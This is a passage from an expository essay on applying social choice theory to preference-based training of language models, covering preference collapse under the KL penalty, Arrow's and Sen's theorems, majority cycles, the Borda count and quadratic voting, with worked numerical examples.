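π(y | x) / π(z | x) = (π₀(y | x) / π₀(z | x)) · exp((r(x, y) − r(x, z))/β)

Halving β squares the exponential factor. In the running example, M's reward is only 0.03 above P's and 0.55 above Q's. If the starting model is equally likely to write each response, the best policy has these probabilities:

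| β | M | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 43% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, the first choice of 30% of the population has almost disappeared. At β = 0.01, the majority's first choice has almost disappeared too, because of a gap so small that a slightly different sample of annotators could reverse it. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so these values don't describe any particular chatbot.

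*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a policy trained only to maximise reward will always give the first. The KL penalty softens this, but it also carries over the starting model's tendencies. Suppose that 56% of people prefer the first of two responses, the reward model captures this exactly, and β is 1. The trained policy gives the first response 56% of the time if the starting model gave it half the time, but only 24% of the time if the starting model gave it 20% of the time.

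The distortion therefore doesn't depend on a flawed reward model. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with another from the same mathematical family doesn't remove it. Stopping training early doesn't fully remove it either, because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, −log π(y | x). The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which matches the preference shares that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In tests of a version of this on two small language models, the divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

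This method matches the policy to the reward model, which may not match the public. In the running example, it would produce M 39% of the time, P 38% and Q 23%, as in the top row of the table, but 14% of people rank M first, 56% rank P first and 30% rank Q first. Matching works as intended only if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores describes the population, which is not the case here.

Some evidence suggests that deployed language models amplify majority views. Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports studies in which fine-tuning amplified majority views and made responses less varied. The formula explains how optimisation could cause this, but the training text and the choice of annotators could produce similar results, so it is hard to say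 how much is due to optimisation.

Concentration is sometimes appropriate. An election also gives the whole office to a candidate with 51% of the vote, and a user who asks a factual question wants the best answer every time. If the aim is to pick one winner, a policy that always gives the winning response achieves it. The objection to concentration is stronger when a prompt has several reasonable answers, when the same community loses on one prompt after another, or when the winner's lead is smaller than the error in measuring it.

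The formula also shows that a trained policy can violate an axiom that its reward satisfies. Suppose everyone prefers response y to response z, and the reward satisfies unanimity by scoring y 3 points higher. If the starting model writes z 100 times as often as y and β is 1, the trained policy will still write z about five times as often as y.

### Prompts and people outside the sample

Voters in an election rank the candidates who are standing, whereas a reward model's scores are mostly predictions about cases that no annotator judged. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of such cases: new responses, new prompts, and people outside the sample of annotators. OpenAI's test on held-out labellers covered only the third kind, and only for people recruited in the same way as the training labellers.

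The result also depends on which people label which prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) models training data as a distribution over pairs of a person and a question, while deployment has its own distribution of questions. If one community labels most of the prompts on a topic, its views count for more on that topic, whatever its share of the population. The prompts themselves can also be unbalanced. Procaccia and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic let crowdworkers talk to its models about any topic they liked.

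An invented example shows how training a reward model can settle a dispute that nobody voted on. Everyone values accuracy equally, but one community likes formal prose as much as another dislikes it. In every training pair, one response is one unit more accurate and half a unit more formal than the other. The first community gains 1.5 from that response and the second gains 0.5, so everyone chooses it.

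These labels cannot show whether people chose the response for its accuracy or its formality. With a penalty on large weights, the fitted reward model weights each feature in proportion to how much the responses differed on it, so accuracy gets twice the weight of formality, say 2 and 1. If two new responses are equally accurate but one is a unit more formal, the reward model predicts that σ(1), or 73%, of people will prefer the formal one. It would make the same prediction even if 90% of the population disliked formal prose, because both communities gave the same answers in training.

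Wojtowicz and colleagues give a formula for who gains and who loses in such cases. They assume that utilities are linear in the features and compare the trained model with one that chooses at random. The benefit to person n is

Uₙ = E[ (α · θₙ) · (σ(α · θ) − ½) ]

where α is the difference in features between the two responses on offer, θₙ is the person's own weights, θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over the choices that arise in deployment. On a choice about formality alone, the people who like it gain 0.23 and the people who dislike it lose 0.23. On a choice like those in the training data, they gain 0.64 and 0.21, respectively.

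Whether the second community gains or loses on average therefore depends on what users ask. It gains if fewer than about 48% of the choices are about formality alone, and loses if more are. The annotators, labels and reward model could be the same in both cases, so an audit of the training data would not show whether the community gains or loses.

One response is to collect comparisons that separate the features. Hollender and Kraiczy extend unanimity to all possible comparisons, including those missing from the data, and prove that a linear reward satisfies it under two ideal conditions: the training comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the differences in features are all the same size. Unanimity can fail despite even coverage if the sizes vary with direction.

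A developer can rescale the differences fairly easily, but covering the directions evenly may require new weights or new data. Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt this is a defect, because the axiom would make the reward jump from one group's preferences to the other's when the first group's share fell from just above half to just below it.

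They leave open which distribution of comparisons should be the standard. Covering all comparisons evenly gives the same weight to differences that users care about every day and to ones that rarely arise. Sampling from real use avoids this but gives the most active users the most influence over which disagreements the reward model learns to settle.

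## Impossibility results and what they rule out

The failures described so far come from limited data, near-copies, restricted reward models or strong optimisation. Arrow's theorem applies even when a developer has none of these problems and knows how everyone ranks every response.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow took a fixed set of alternatives and a finite group of people, each of whom ranks all the alternatives, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions for a rule that combines these rankings:

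- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the rule respects unanimous strict preferences.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: opinions about a third alternative never affect how two others rank.

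Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two alternatives. With only two, majority voting meets them all.

One standard proof uses "decisive" groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they all strictly prefer one response to another. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Because the population is finite, repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

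The running example shows how a decisive group shrinks, with one of its members overruling every other community on some pair. Suppose that communities A and C are decisive together, and that B changes its ranking to Q, P, M. A still ranks P, M, Q and C still ranks M, Q, P. Both A and C prefer M to Q, so M ranks above Q collectively. If P also ranks above Q, A has prevailed on that pair against both other communities. If P doesn't rank above Q, then M must rank above P, and C has prevailed on that pair against both A and B.

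Independence extends A's power beyond this one pair. Suppose the rule ranked P above Q when A preferred P and every other community preferred Q. Now let A rank P first, Q second and M third, while every other community ranks Q first. The rule still ranks P above Q, because no community's preference between those two has changed. It ranks Q above M by unanimity, so it must also rank P above M. The other communities could have ranked P and M in either order, so A's preference alone decides that pair too. Repeating this step gives A the same power over every pair.

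### Which conditions a trained model meets

Standard preference data are ordinal and usually contain less information than Arrow's theorem lets a rule use. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only the share of people who prefer one response to another. A rule that uses these shares still combines rankings, so the theorem applies to it.

Unrestricted domain also fits the usual procedure, because a developer chooses the loss function before collecting the labels. Three annotators ranking three responses can produce 2,197 profiles, since each annotator has 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed. Arrow required a rule to handle every profile only if nothing is known about people's preferences in advance. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule needn't cover someone who wants a smaller slice. A developer could similarly rule out some profiles for a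 factual question, but this is much harder for a political one.

A reward model always produces a collective ranking, because its scores are numbers. But users don't need a ranking. They receive a response, which the policy can choose at random. Arrow first required a ranking because he thought rational choice needed one. After criticism, he argued instead that without a ranking, the final choice can depend on the order in which people compare the alternatives, as it does when majorities cycle.

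When a reward model can score each response independently, standard training is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. When the scores depend on shared parameters, the model can also violate unanimity by ranking one response above another that everyone prefers.

### Mishra's argument about democratic training

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. Mishra treats the people who compare responses as voters and equal treatment of them as the democratic norm. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and always yields a ranking must follow a single person's ranking.

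The argument assumes that a democratic rule must satisfy independence, but one can reject that assumption. Treating annotators equally only requires anonymity, which the Borda count and the Copeland rule both satisfy. Mishra notes that nondictatorship is too weak to capture democracy, since two people could share all the power without violating it, but offers no comparable argument for independence. Anyone who thinks opinions about Q can be relevant to choosing between P and M has no reason to accept the conclusion.

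Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, so two companies whose annotators have identical preferences could build different models. This doesn't require Arrow's theorem, and it is enough to support one of Mishra's practical recommendations, that each company should publish its voting rule.

### Communities with authority over their own affairs

Mishra also relied on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen thought some choices should be left to the individual, so a person who wants pink walls should have them even if most people would prefer them white. He proved that no rule for choosing among alternatives can handle every combination of individual preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over some pair of alternatives. The theorem requires neither independence nor a collective ranking, so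 giving those up doesn't avoid the conflict.

Communities make a similar claim when they want to decide how a model answers their own members. Suppose a strict community and a permissive one disagree about whether the model should answer questions about sex frankly, and the developer can allow frank answers for either community's members.

| Who gets frank answers | Strict community's ranking | Permissive community's ranking |
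|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 3rd |
| Only the strict community | 2nd | 1st |
| Only the permissive community | 3rd | 2nd |

An AI system could give frank answers to nobody, only to the strict community, or only to the permissive community. The strict community would prefer that nobody get them, but trusts its own members to read them critically. The permissive community thinks the strict community's members need them most. The strict community's authority over its own members rules out giving frank answers only to them, because it would rather nobody got them. The permissive community's authority over its own members rules out giving frank answers to nobody, because it would rather its own members got them. Both communities would rather the strict community alone got frank answers than the permissive community alone, so unanimity rules out giving them only to the permissive community, and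 none of the three options is left. Adding a fourth option, frank answers for everyone, wouldn't help if the strict community still refused them for its own members.

Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce this conflict. The rights he gives two annotators put the second statement above the third and the third above the first. The only preference the annotators share is for the third over the first, which agrees with this order. The rule can therefore choose the second statement without violating either annotator's rights or their shared preference.

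The paradox arises when people have preferences about each other's affairs. If each community cared only about its own members, both would be content with frank answers for only the permissive community. Mishra nevertheless concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem doesn't support such a strong claim, because it shows that every rule fails for some possible set of preferences, which may not be the set people actually have.

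Mishra's remedy is to build models for narrower groups. In the example, separate models would give frank answers only to the permissive community. This respects both communities' authority but violates unanimity, because both would prefer frank answers to go only to the strict community. This violation seems acceptable, since the arrangement they both prefer gives frank answers only to people who refuse them. A single model that adapted its answers to the user would achieve the same result.

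### How often majorities cycle

Impossibility theorems concern the worst case, and An and Du warn that requiring worst-case guarantees can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. How much cycles matter in practice therefore depends on how common they are.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model "captures" a population's preferences if it gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher score. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward model exists if and only if majority preferences don't form a cycle. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six strict rankings produced a cycle.

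Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses, n, increases. If at least three labellers independently draw a strict ranking, and every ranking is equally likely, then

Pr(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple calculation for three labellers shows why. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. A larger set of responses splits into n/3 separate triples, each with an independent one-in-18 chance of cycling, so the probability that none of them cycles is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses and at least 99.6% with 300.

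This result concerns a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as one about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can make cycles rarer. Liu and colleagues also prove their bound for the Luce model, in which each response y has a weight λ(y). Each annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the constants in the bound now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators. As more annotators join, the share who prefer y to z approaches λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards equal to log λ, so for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, cycles eventually become rare.

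Neither model describes communities in conflict, because both treat people as independent draws from a single distribution. In the running example, 56% of the population belongs to community A and shares one ranking. The majority in every pair follows that ranking, so adding responses can't create a cycle. If no community has a majority, the risk of a cycle depends on how the communities' rankings relate. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that majorities over many responses are consistent, but it doesn't estimate how often real communities produce cycles.

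Some cycles also leave a clear winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. In their models, the chance of such a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers.

### Detail and consistency in reward models

A reward model can only be inconsistent about responses that it can tell apart. This is the source of the trade-off between representation and rationalizability that Dong and colleagues describe, where "rationalizability" means that a single score can reproduce the preferences. As before, w is the true share of people who prefer y to z. Let w_φ be the average share over all pairs that look the same as y and z to the reward model's features, φ. The loss above its unavoidable minimum L* is

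L(r) − L* = E[ KL(w ‖ w_φ) ] + E[ KL(w_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z))) ]

These are the two losses described earlier, the first from merging different responses and the second from inconsistency. If all responses look the same to the model, every share becomes 50%, and equal scores fit perfectly. If the model can distinguish every response, the first loss is zero and all the loss comes from inconsistency.

In the running example, features that distinguish all three responses leave an average loss of 0.009 per pair, all of it in the second term. If the features can't distinguish M from Q, the second term falls to zero, because 56% of people prefer P to each of them and a reward gap of 0.24 fits both comparisons perfectly. But the model then treats M and Q as equally good, although 70% of people prefer M, and this raises the first term to 0.027. The less detailed features fit worse overall in this example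 and change the winner from M to P.

This example shows that the second term can be positive without a majority cycle. The score gaps around any three responses must add up to zero, and the second term is positive whenever the true percentages would require a different total. In the two-to-one cycle described earlier, each gap would have to be log 2, for a total of 3 log 2.

Dong and colleagues prove that adding detail never increases the average squared error from merging responses, as long as the new features keep every distinction the old ones made. For inconsistency, they show only that a lower bound rises with detail, so the inconsistency itself could sometimes fall. The same trade-off applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

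Training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best level of detail. Dong and colleagues model repeated training in which each round makes high-reward responses more common. In their model, neither source of loss is certain to shrink, and training settles only when all remaining responses have the same reward.

### Ways out and what they cost

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if people report how strongly they prefer each response and the developer can compare those strengths across people. Ranking responses by average utility then respects unanimity and never produces a cycle. Opinions about Q also can't change the order of P and M, as long as the utilities of P and M stay fixed.

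Those utilities are hard to measure. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that offering someone a choice between P and M shows which she prefers, but no such test shows how strongly she prefers it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they measure her attitude to risk. Asking people to report strengths also gives them a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two responses. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voting rules based on rankings can reward misreporting too, but majority voting between two responses doesn't.

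Another way out is available when preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the responses can be placed on a line so that everyone likes a response less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that majorities don't cycle in this case. The order P, M, Q works for all three communities in the running example. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order works for the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle. A developer can't make people's preferences single-peaked, though, and a dispute that involves accuracy, tone and politics may not fit on one line. Even when it does, majority voting can leave a minority with nothing. In the example, it reproduces community A's ranking.

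A developer can also drop the requirement of a collective ranking, but relaxing it only slightly achieves little. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which a fixed group decides the outcome when its members agree and each member can veto any strict preference. Lotteries are a more promising alternative. In the method that Liu and colleagues analyse, two policies compete to write the response that more people prefer. The solution is a random mix of responses unless one response beats all the others. The drawback is that chance partly decides what each user is told.

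Training separate models, or giving different users separate answers, avoids having to combine the communities' preferences. But people within a community disagree, and Arrow's theorem applies to them too. Separate answers also don't help when everyone needs the same answer, such as when a public body uses a model to draft a single policy.

### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

The remaining option is to give up one of the axioms, usually independence. Maskin argues that independence is too strict because it prevents a rule from using information about how strongly people feel.

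Maskin gives an example in which 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, x gets 245 points per 100 voters and y gets 210. If the 45% move z to the bottom, x still has 245 points, but y now has 255 and wins. Independence forbids this change of winner because no voter has changed her ranking of x against y. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, since voters who place z between x and y probably see a larger difference between x and y than voters who place z last.

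This inference assumes that, before seeing any rankings, an observer has no reason to expect more utility from one candidate than from another. For any three utility levels, if a voter ranks z between x and y, then x and y have the highest and lowest levels. If the voter ranks z first or last, x and y have two neighbouring levels, so the gap between them is smaller.

Maskin's modified independence condition therefore allows the collective ranking of two alternatives to depend on how many others each person places between them, but not on anything else about those others. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, continuity and three further conditions:

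- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if an alternative rises relative to another in some people's rankings, it doesn't fall relative to it in the collective ranking, and any tie between the two breaks in its favour.
- Ranking consistency: if separate parts of the population all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes first for the whole population.

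Nearly all standard voting rules satisfy the other conditions, so modified independence distinguishes the Borda count. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite populations with an axiom that stops a rule from overreacting to small changes in preferences. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also proves a finite version. However, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, showed that with exactly three candidates, rules far from the Borda count can satisfy modified independence and other sensible criteria.

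*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in a different way. Combined with five other axioms, this version leads to a different rule, Split Cycle, which disregards the weakest majority in each cycle. The case for the Borda count therefore depends on accepting that a response's position in a ranking is evidence of how strongly people feel.

Standard reward training only partly fits Maskin's defence. It gives more weight to responses that the starting model writes often, which violates neutrality. Near-copies also make it less reliable to infer how strongly someone prefers x to y from the number of responses ranked between them, because a paraphrase of x can add to that number without the preference being any stronger. And the inference is only right on average, so the Borda count can still treat a serious loss and a trivial one the same way.

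## Quadratic voting and the strength of preferences

Comparisons leave out how much people care, so they can't always show which response has the highest average utility. In the running example, raising M's utility for members of community A from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change any comparison, but it lifts M's average from 0.51 to 0.63, above P's 0.56.

Halpern and colleagues explain that even if people choose inconsistently, at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons can't reliably identify which of two responses is better on average. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response by 1 unit and 30% prefer the second by 5 units. The first wins 51.4% of comparisons, although the second is better by 0.8 units on average. The first would win the same share if everyone preferred it by 0.055 units. The model's logistic curve is almost flat at large gaps, so doubling a strong preference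 hardly changes a person's answers.

Forced choices can also produce disagreement where there is little conflict. Someone who finds two responses equally good or equally bad still has to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in forced-choice data comes from lasting differences between people, views hidden by a choice between two options, or both.

### What richer feedback recovers

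*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) determines how much more a developer must ask people whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. The paper writes θ for a person's weights and assumes that θ has length 1 for everyone. It also assumes that, for any direction in the feature space, the developer can find two responses that differ in that direction.

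Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developer picks a direction q at random and shows a person two responses that differ in that direction. She chooses the first if θ · q is positive. The directions to which she would answer "the first" make up half of a sphere centred on θ, so their average points along θ. Let a(q) be 1 if a person picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Averaging over people and directions gives

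E[θ] = E[ a(q) · q ] / c

where c depends only on the number of features (it is about 0.32 for two). The average utility of a response is then E[θ] · φ(y), where φ(y) is its list of features.

This seems to contradict the impossibility result, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also prove for anonymous preferences in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, but the two results rest on different assumptions. A person's choices between many different pairs show how she trades one feature against another, but not how much she cares overall. Ge and colleagues treat that overall strength as equal across people by giving every θ the same length. If one community cared twice as much as another about everything, their method would still count the two equally.

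One comparison per person also can't show how unequally a response treats people. Suppose half the population likes formal prose and the other half dislikes it just as much. Every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if they disagreed about humour instead, so a developer who wants to avoid dividing people can't tell from the data which trait divides them. This matters for goals such as "risk-adjusted welfare", which is average utility minus α times the standard deviation of people's utilities. In the running example, M beats P on this measure once α is above about 0.16.

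Two comparisons from the same person solve the problem. If the dispute is about formality, someone who picks the more formal response once will pick it again, but the developer can see this pattern only by keeping each person's two answers together. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore any welfare measure that depends on it. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches the same result under mild conditions for people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

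A single question can identify the whole distribution of preferences if it measures their strength. Ge and colleagues model a graded question that a person answers "yes" only if she prefers the first response by more than a threshold, and the method works for nearly every threshold. When people disagree about formality, half the population answers "yes" to a pair that differs only in formality, and almost no one does to a pair that differs only in humour. However, the developer must be able to produce pairs in which the two responses always differ by the same amount, because otherwise a strong preference might only mean that they were very different.

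Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources of information. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify the distribution under suitable conditions, and the time someone takes to answer can indicate how strongly they feel. Response times are easy to record, but people also answer slowly because a text is long or they are tired. Methods that infer strength from training have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that differences in response length can change the strength scale such a method fits, even when the preferences are equally strong.

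### Why the price is quadratic

All these methods assume honest answers, although people can exaggerate without penalty. Quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl set out in 2018, makes voters pay to express stronger preferences. A voter may cast as many votes as she likes, but v votes on an option cost v² units of money. Four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 units.

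To see why the price should be quadratic, take a choice between P and M. Let s be a voter's stake, meaning the amount she would pay to get the result she prefers. Let p be the chance that one extra vote changes the result, and let c scale the price. Casting v votes gains her about

p · s · v − c · v²

Each further vote adds p · s to the first term and costs about 2cv. She stops buying votes when these are equal, at v = p · s / (2c). If p is the same for everyone, people cast votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with the larger total stake wins.

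Among prices that are powers of v, only v² makes votes proportional to the stake. With a price of v³, votes grow with the square root of the stake, and with a price of v^1.5, they grow with its square. In the running example, a member of B has a stake of 0.5 in choosing M over P, and a member of C has a stake of 1. A member of A has a stake of 0.6 in choosing P if M is worth 0.4 to her, and 0.4 if M is worth 0.6. The table gives the total votes for P and M per 100 people, omitting each row's constant factor.

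| Price of v votes | Votes for P and M when A values M at 0.4 | Votes for P and M when A values M at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 20.2 to 21.5 | 9.0 to 21.5 |
| v² | 33.6 to 29.0 | 22.4 to 29.0 |
| v³ | 43.4 to 35.2 | 35.4 to 35.2 |
| One free vote each | 56 to 44 | 56 to 44 |

Only the quadratic price picks the response with the higher average utility in both columns. The person with the largest stake dominates as the price approaches a fixed charge per vote, and the result approaches majority rule as the exponent grows. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as "an optimal intermediate point between the extremes of dictatorship and majority rule" (quoted in Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*).

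Lalley and Weyl's theorem concerns an equilibrium, where no voter can gain by changing only her own votes. As Georgescu and colleagues report it, if voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will change the result, quadratic pricing is the only rule that always leads to the option with the greatest total utility. The original model covers a single yes-or-no decision. Voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution and know only that distribution. The organiser shares each voter's payment equally among the others, so the refund a voter receives doesn't depend on her own votes.

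These assumptions are strong. A voter who thinks her votes are twice as likely to matter buys twice as many, so the totals reflect voters' beliefs about their influence as well as their stakes. The assumption that preferences are drawn independently also describes communities poorly, because their members tend to want the same thing.

Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, use a later version of the rule that handles two or more options and picks one at random, with better odds for options that get more votes. They allow any set of utilities but assume that voters know each other's utilities. For two options, they prove that in equilibrium the group gets at least a fraction 1 − O(T^(−2/5)) of the best achievable welfare, where T is that welfare divided by the largest value any one person places on an option. If T grows 32-fold, the bound on the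 loss falls to a quarter of its previous size, so the guarantee is strongest in a large group where no individual has an unusually large stake.

### Equal budgets of credits

Charging money for influence over a public decision favours the rich. If money matters half as much to community B's members as to everyone else, they buy twice as many votes. M then beats P by 44 to 33.6 in the first column of the table, even though P has the higher average utility. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos (2017) therefore proposed giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several decisions.

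With credits, the cost of a vote is the influence a voter gives up elsewhere. Suppose she has B credits, her stakes in the questions are s₁, s₂ and so on, and her votes are equally likely to matter on each. Her best choice is to cast

vⱼ = √B · sⱼ / √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

votes on question j. With 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4, she casts 6 and 8 votes, which cost 36 + 64 = 100. Someone with stakes of 0.3 and 0.4 casts exactly the same votes. A budget thus records which questions matter most to a person but not whether she cares more than other people do. Ge and colleagues make the same adjustment when they give every person's weights a length of 1.

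Whether this is a defect depends on one's view of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Equal budgets are a reasonable way to treat people equally if one doubts, as Arrow did, that such comparisons are possible. But if one thinks a group with more at stake should have more influence, equal budgets remove some of the information that quadratic voting was meant to collect.

When there is only one question and everyone has the same number of credits, quadratic voting is the same as majority voting and ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Everyone spends all 100 credits on the question and casts 10 votes, so P beats M by 560 to 440 however much community A values M.

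Adding a second question can make votes reflect intensity again, but the result then depends on which question is added. Suppose community A has a stake of 0.4 in some other dispute and the other communities don't care about it. If M is worth 0.4 to A, P beats M by 466 to 440. If M is worth 0.6, M wins by 440 to 396. In both cases, the response with the higher average utility wins. But if A's stake in the other dispute were only 0.1, A's members would save few credits for it, and P would win by 543 to 440 even when M is worth 0.6 to them. Whoever writes the list of questions can therefore change the result on one question by changing another. Voters may also save their credits for questions where they expect a close result, which further weakens the link between votes and stakes.

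### Training on the votes

There are several ways to turn such votes into a training signal. The least disruptive is to keep the usual comparisons and weight each one by the votes behind it:

L(r) = −E[ v · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ]

Developers already use losses of this kind with ordinary strength ratings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* cites HelpSteer2-Preference, which compares a strength-weighted Bradley–Terry loss with one that shifts the score gap by a margin. Annotators there give up nothing to report a stronger preference, so they don't have the incentives that quadratic voting creates.

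For a single pair, the weighted loss puts the response with more votes first. It is less reliable when one set of scores has to fit several pairs. Suppose M is worth 0.45 to community A, and people cast votes in proportion to their stakes on all three pairs. P has the higher average utility, 0.56 to 0.54, and gets more votes than M in their direct contest. But the best-fitting scores put M ahead of P by 0.07, because M gets 68% of the votes against Q and P gets 60%. P beats Q by 19 votes per 100 people and M beats Q by 17, but many more votes are cast in P's contest with Q, so P's percentage is closer to even. Weighting the loss adds intensity to the data but still partly rewards a response for winning contests that few people care about.

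A developer can avoid this by asking people to spread positive and negative votes directly on the responses, and training the reward model to predict each response's vote total. Suppose each person has 100 credits for the three responses, and votes on each according to how far its value to her is above or below her average for the three. The totals per 100 people are as follows.

| Response | A values M at 0.4 | A values M at 0.6 |
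|---|---|---|
| P | 108 | 56 |
| M | 47 | 151 |
| Q | −155 | −207 |

The right response wins in both cases without anyone paying money, because each person had more than one response to spend credits on. The totals can also serve directly as rewards. With the KL penalty, the best policy then shifts probability towards responses with higher totals, following the same kind of exponential formula that Monroe and Waggoner use to choose between options.

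These totals assume that people vote sincerely, but Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting over several options can reward a voter for putting another option above her favourite. If members of community B expect Q to lose, they should spend their credits on M and against P. By the same theorem, the rule satisfies independence of clones and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but both definitions hold the votes for existing options fixed when a new one is added. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget of credits. Someone who spends all her credits on one response gives it 10 votes, but if the model writes it twice, she can give each copy only about 7. Two paraphrases can therefore split their supporters' votes, as they do under plurality rule.

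Budgets also don't suit the way developers collect labels. Annotators usually see different prompts, so one who receives trivial prompts would spend her credits on trivial differences, and her votes would look as strong in the data as those of an annotator who had to divide her credits among serious disputes.

Voting on written principles avoids that problem. Everyone votes on the same short list, and a language model then judges responses by the winning principles. People can spend most of their credits on a principle about frank medical advice and few on one about formatting, without judging thousands of texts. But the vote leaves much of the decision to the person or model applying the principles. A principle that responses should be balanced on political topics might favour M or a response that sets out P and Q side by side.

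### An experiment on the governance of a language model

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested quadratic voting with 114 US residents who used generative AI. Participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and had 48 hours to vote on four possible changes to the model.

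The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. For each voting method, the researchers divided the tokens equally in one group and gave 80% of them to 20% of participants in the other. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants spent on each option.

| Option | Quadratic, equal (29 people) | Quadratic, unequal (30) | Weighted, equal (27) | Weighted, unequal (28) |
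|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Add a user feedback loop | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

Every group ranked the four options in the same order, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes. The effects on how people saw the process were clearer. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each made participants less worried about unexpected outcomes (p = 0.013 and p = 0.038), and combining them had a further effect (p = 0.002). Equal tokens also made the process seem more politically equal. Satisfaction with the voting process hardly differed between groups, ranging from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and was lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens. With fewer than 31 people in each group and many comparisons,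 any one of these results could be due to chance.

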